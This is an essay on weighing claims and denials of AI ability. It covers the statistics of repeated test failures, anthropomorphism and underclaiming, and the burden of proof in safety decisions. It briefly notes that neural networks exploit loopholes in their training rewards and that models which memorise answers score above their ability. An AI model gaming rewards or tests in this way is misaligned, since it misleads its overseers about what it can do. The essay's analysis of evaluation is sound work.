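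The burden of proof depends on what people claim, not on whether they are enthusiasts or sceptics. A sceptic who says that a model got a particular sum wrong needs only a transcript. An enthusiast who says that a model can do any intellectual work a person can do has about as heavy a burden as a sceptic who says no machine ever will.

The word "cannot" can hide these differences. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed tasks that most experts agreed AI could not perform. One was generating text without false statements "with very high reliability". Saying that AI cannot do this is a claim about its success rate, which a sample of answers can support. Another was solving problems that require novel insight, and no sample of failures could establish that AI cannot do so.

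A broad claim that AI cannot do something needs a reason, such as a proof or a known mechanism. The attempted proof that human-like AI can't be learned from data would have provided one if it had worked. Some arguments succeed only because of how they define their terms. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts this if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it. But the argument then implies nothing about how well a system can do tasks that involve only language. By this definition, a translation program could use a rich internal model of the world to interpret every sentence, translate perfectly, and still have no access to meaning. Bowman found later papers that cited the argument as though it showed that language models perform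 badly.

### What a hundred failures show

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to do a task 100 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of 100 failures is (1 − p)^100. This probability is 5% when p is 2.95%, and smaller for any higher p. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%.

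Surgeons face the same problem when a complication has not happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons take 3/n as the upper limit on a complication's rate if it has not occurred in n operations and n is more than 30.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
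| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

A success rate below 3% can still matter. If the true rate is 1%, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no success. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts and has a program check the answers will almost certainly find at least one correct answer.

The limit also applies only to the way the model was prompted. The language model Chinchilla did worse than chance on some nested sentences until Lampinen put two easy examples in the prompt. More tests without the examples would have given a more precise estimate of its success rate under that prompt but revealed little about what Chinchilla could do. A single fault in the test software can also spoil all 100 attempts, making them hardly more informative than one.

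Trying 100 different prompts is better, but if the evaluator picks them at random, 100 failures show only that fewer than about 3% of such prompts work. People who want the answer look for a prompt that works rather than picking at random, and may then share it.

Because of these problems, Bengio and colleagues consider it difficult to prove that a system can't do a dangerous task. They also warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because testers often miss faults, especially when they have limited access or resources. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". It recommends research into efficient ways of inferring that a model has a rare or suppressed ability that is hard to bring out in a laboratory.

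*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes treating test results as lower bounds on what a model can do, since an unknown prompt or a better harness might bring out more. This is a sensible way to read failures, but a score is a lower bound only if the successes are genuine. A model that has memorised the answers can score above its ability.

Failures also become outdated faster than successes. Bowman points out that developers deliberately reproduce each model's successes in the next generation, but not its failures. The successors of a 2024 model can probably do what it could do, but we have to test them to find out whether they still fail where it failed.

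### Reasons to be stricter with claims of ability

One reason to be stricter with claims of ability than with denials is that people readily see minds in machines. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, mostly turned users' remarks into questions, yet some users felt it understood them. Researchers now call this tendency the ELIZA effect. Melanie Mitchell illustrates it in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* with photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all seem to be smiling. The baby is probably happy, but the monkey's expression signals terror, and the robot is running a program.

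The ELIZA effect is a good reason to give impressions of understanding little weight. Suppose that a conversation gives people a strong impression of understanding 90% of the time when a system understands and 80% of the time when it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the impression raises the probability that the system understands from 50% to only 53%. The ELIZA effect does not weaken evidence that doesn't depend on impressions, such as a computer-checked proof.

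Scientists can also be too quick to accept an appealing result. In an example Mitchell gives, psychologists in 2007 showed babies a puppet trying to climb a hill. One puppet helped it up and another pushed it down, and almost all the babies then reached for the helper. The psychologists concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When this team made the climber bounce only after being pushed down, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed it. The original study's first author replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that the new puppet shows had made the climber's goal unclear. In 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

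Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this back-and-forth, and that journals and conferences are biased against negative results. If so, published work makes AI look more capable than it is, and readers should take that into account. But Mitchell advises researchers to doubt their own hypotheses as well as other people's, and the sceptical explanation of the babies' choices was also a hypothesis that needed testing.

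Money is another reason to hold claims of AI capability to a stricter standard than denials. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that AGI has no precise meaning and that its definitions mainly suit the people trying to build it. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tested for it by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI have attracted huge investments and helped to justify limits on regulation. They advise asking what problems people are trying to cover up when they talk about AGI.

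If a company would announce a breakthrough whether or not it had one, its announcement is not evidence of a breakthrough. That is a strong reason to want independent checks, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. OpenAI had a strong incentive to claim the unit distance disproof, and the mathematicians who checked it found it correct. Critics also have books to sell and reputations to protect, though far less money is at stake. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as good at one thing, predicting words from other words, which is a claim about capability that the companies' motives don't support.

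Bayes' rule supports the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Suppose that a model with some ability would pass a test 90% of the time and a model without it only 5% of the time. If we start with a 50% credence that the model has the ability, a pass raises it to 95%. If we start at 1%, a pass raises it only to 15%, and a second independent pass raises it to 77%.

But it can be hard to say which claim is extraordinary. People can use well-tested physics to justify giving a perpetual motion machine a low starting probability, but nobody has a comparable theory for judging whether a large network can reason. One person may start at 1% and another at 30%, and neither can show that the other is wrong. Denials can be extraordinary too. Denying that any computer program could solve a famous open problem in mathematics by itself was an ordinary position in 2015 but had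 become an extraordinary one by December 2026.

### The opposite bias

People can also be too slow to recognise abilities in others. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for denying in advance that other animals have humanlike traits, or that we have animal ones. *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It* quotes his view that the danger of anthropodenial is greatest with species close to us. With more distant species, the greater risk is anthropomorphism, seeing human traits that aren't there.

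By that rule, we should worry more about anthropomorphism with machines, since they are not related to us at all. But a language model has learned from a huge amount of human writing, so it may be close to us in some ways and distant in others. Research on animals shows that bias can go either way, but it doesn't show which bias is more common in judgements about AI. There is some evidence of bias against machines, such as the research Hussain and colleagues cite on algorithm aversion, the tendency to rely on human advisers even when an algorithm's advice is as good or better.

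The philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a related mistake, which he calls "anthropofabulation": judging animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) gives the example of experiments in which children sat on a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen. Researchers can easily overlook this difference if they assume that human ability doesn't depend on such help.

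Buckner finds similar mistakes in common criticisms of neural networks. Critics have mocked image classifiers for confidently naming objects in pictures that look meaningless to people. But the networks had to choose from a list of labels and couldn't answer that the picture showed nothing, as a person could. In experiments, people who also had to choose from a list could predict the networks' answers with high accuracy.

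Critics also say that networks need far more data than people do. The Go program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, could have played at most 50,000. Buckner replies that we undercount human experience. At ten views a second, a baby who plays with a toy for ten minutes sees 6,000 examples of it rather than one, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. The correction is fair, but nobody knows how much of the 2,000-fold gap in Go it would remove.

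People exploit loopholes in reward systems, just as networks exploit loopholes in how their trainers reward them, which is another behavior critics complain about. Players of the video game Fallout 4 have spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a few points. We attribute this to a flaw in the game and don't conclude that the players can't think.

These comparisons remove some reasons for denying that networks are intelligent, but they don't establish that networks are. Buckner acknowledges this and sets aside language, causal reasoning and the transfer of skills to very different tasks. The fact that networks share some human weaknesses is not evidence that they share human strengths.

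### Modesty, consistency and observable tests

Hussain and colleagues propose three principles for judging whether language models think. One is modesty about human thought, since people have often been wrong about what makes them special and still don't understand how their own minds work. This principle also applies to enthusiasts, because if we don't know how people reason, we should be slow to say that a model reasons the same way.

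Their second principle, consistency, is to hold people and machines to the same standard. If a silly mistake shows that a model can't think, our own illusions and fallacies should count against us too. People sometimes dismiss a model's answers as mere memorisation without measuring how much it has memorised or considering how often people rely on memory for problems that seem to need reasoning. Vannacci argues that we know how LLMs work but not how people do. That would be a reason to treat them differently if we really knew how LLMs work. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) makes a similar point about AI systems' reports of their inner states, arguing that inconsistent standards are a fault even if they lead to the right answer.

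We can consistently draw different conclusions from the same bar exam score for a law graduate and a model, since we know more about law graduates. But Millière and Rathkopf point out a real inconsistency. Psychologists recognize that people can pass a test without having the competence it is meant to measure, or fail it despite having that competence. Researchers who study language models apply this caution almost entirely to the models' successes.

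The third principle is to focus on what people can observe. Hussain and colleagues warn that some rejections of machine thought have no testable consequences. If a critic says that a model lacks "true understanding" but expects it to do everything a system with true understanding would do, no experiment can test the claim. They recommend clear benchmarks, but a benchmark may not measure what its makers intended, so observations of a model's internal mechanisms and of its work outside tests should count too.

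### Underclaiming and moving the goalposts

In 2021 Bowman warned that language researchers had become so wary of hype that many were making the opposite mistake, which he called underclaiming. One of his examples involved a 2017 study that fooled reading-comprehension systems by adding misleading text to the passages. The best system scored 81 on the ordinary test and only 39 on an altered version. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered version, cutting the error rate in half, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

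Research on language models often lagged behind the newest releases. Bowman sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models' behaviour, and none studied a model released after summer 2019. A reader comparing the latest announcements with the latest criticism was therefore comparing new models' successes with old models' failures. On one test of common-sense reasoning, for example, the 2018 model BERT scored slightly below chance, while a later model of similar design scored 96%.

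The way some tests were built also made them misleading. Test-makers tried questions on a model and kept those it got wrong. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly scores zero if the test keeps only the other five. A careful person could also score zero on a test that kept only the questions on which that person disagreed with the majority. Such scores can help compare models or find their weaknesses, but they don't measure how much a model can do.

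Bowman worried mainly that underclaiming would make people distrust researchers and leave them unprepared for more capable systems. Someone who sees a system do useful work every day has little reason to trust a researcher who says it understands nothing, and may then ignore the same researcher's accurate warning that it is biased. He did not think this excused hype. He suggested that anyone reporting a failure specify what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. The models he wrote about are outdated, but the advice still applies. Anyone who cites Apple's 2025 Tower of Hanoi results as a limit on today's models is making the mistake he described.

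Sceptics are also accused of adopting a stricter standard each time a machine meets the last one. Buckner blames this on words like "real" and "genuine". He cites critics who say neural networks don't do "real" learning because they can't justify what they have learned with formal definitions and proofs. Children learning to walk or talk wouldn't meet that standard either.

It can be fair to change a test after a machine passes it. Many people once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence. Deep Blue played well without it, so it was reasonable to stop using chess as a test. But a critic who does this should admit that the earlier prediction was wrong and stop counting machines' earlier failures at chess as evidence that they lacked general intelligence. Likewise, a model's defenders shouldn't dismiss a test the model fails if they would have cited it had the model passed.

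It helps to choose the new test before anyone knows how machines will do on it, and to check that people can pass it. Enthusiasts should follow the same rule, so someone who predicts AGI by a certain date should not adopt a weaker definition when that date arrives.

### When one kind of mistake costs more

Safety decisions seem to justify a different standard, because missing a dangerous ability may be much worse than raising a false alarm. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They did not need to show that the models could do so. In medicine or hiring, the greater danger may be trusting a model with a job it can't do.

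Let p be the probability that a model has some ability. Wrongly assuming that the model lacks the ability causes a loss of M, and wrongly assuming that it has the ability causes a loss of F. Acting as if the model has the ability has the lower expected loss when pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + M). The losses below are illustrative.

| Decision | M, cost of missing a real ability | F, cost of assuming an absent one | Act as if the ability is present when p is above |
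|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to add safeguards against weapons misuse | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Whether to let a model read scans without a doctor | 1 | 20 | 95% |

Suppose the evidence puts p at 30% in both cases. The developer should add the safeguards and the hospital should keep its doctor. They are equally unsure what the model can do, but they act differently because the consequences of a mistake differ. Those consequences could change while the evidence stayed the same. If a region had no radiologists, refusing to use an able model would do more harm, and the hospital's threshold for using it would fall.

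Disputes about the burden of proof in AI safety are often about such decisions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts two positions. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries do. Both positions are about who should have to act when the evidence is inconclusive. A regulator that blocks a model because its safety is unproven has not shown that the model is dangerous, just as a court that acquits someone for lack of proof has not shown that the person is innocent.

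Righetti also argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous either. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but be unable to help a novice make a weapon. The argument is reasonable if the test is much easier than the real task and the evaluators have tried hard to get the model's best performance. If they used a poor prompt, failing the test is much weaker evidence of safety.

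Developers can also allow for mistakes by acting early. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes safety buffers, in which developers set a warning level that a model should reach well before it becomes dangerous. They measure the gap in computing power or months. When a model reaches the warning level, developers take precautions without having to claim that it already has the dangerous ability. Reports of such decisions should not treat "the company could not rule it out", which is a statement about the tests, as if it meant "the model can do it".

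### Questions for a claim and a denial

Anyone who says that AI has or lacks an ability should be able to answer the same questions. The table applies them to two statements from 2026. One is OpenAI's claim that the unit distance disproof showed how deeply "these systems" can reason, in other sciences as well as mathematics. The other is the experts' denial, reported by Bengio and colleagues, that AI could solve problems requiring novel insight.

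| Question | OpenAI's claim | The experts' denial |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | "These systems", though one model produced the proof | All general-purpose AI systems at the time |
| What form does it take? | A general ability that carries over to other sciences | A limit on a broad class of problems |
| What else could explain the evidence? | Great patience and knowledge of many techniques | Too few attempts, weak prompts or a poor harness |
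| How would people do by the same standard? | Very few could have found the proof | Most have never solved such a problem either |
| What would count against it? | Poor results in sciences where answers are hard to check | A solution to a problem that experts had agreed beforehand needs a new idea |

Both statements would have been easier to defend if they had been narrower. OpenAI could have said that its model can sometimes solve open problems in mathematics by using techniques from another field. The experts could have said that AI systems rarely solved open research problems when people asked them to, which somebody could have checked by counting.
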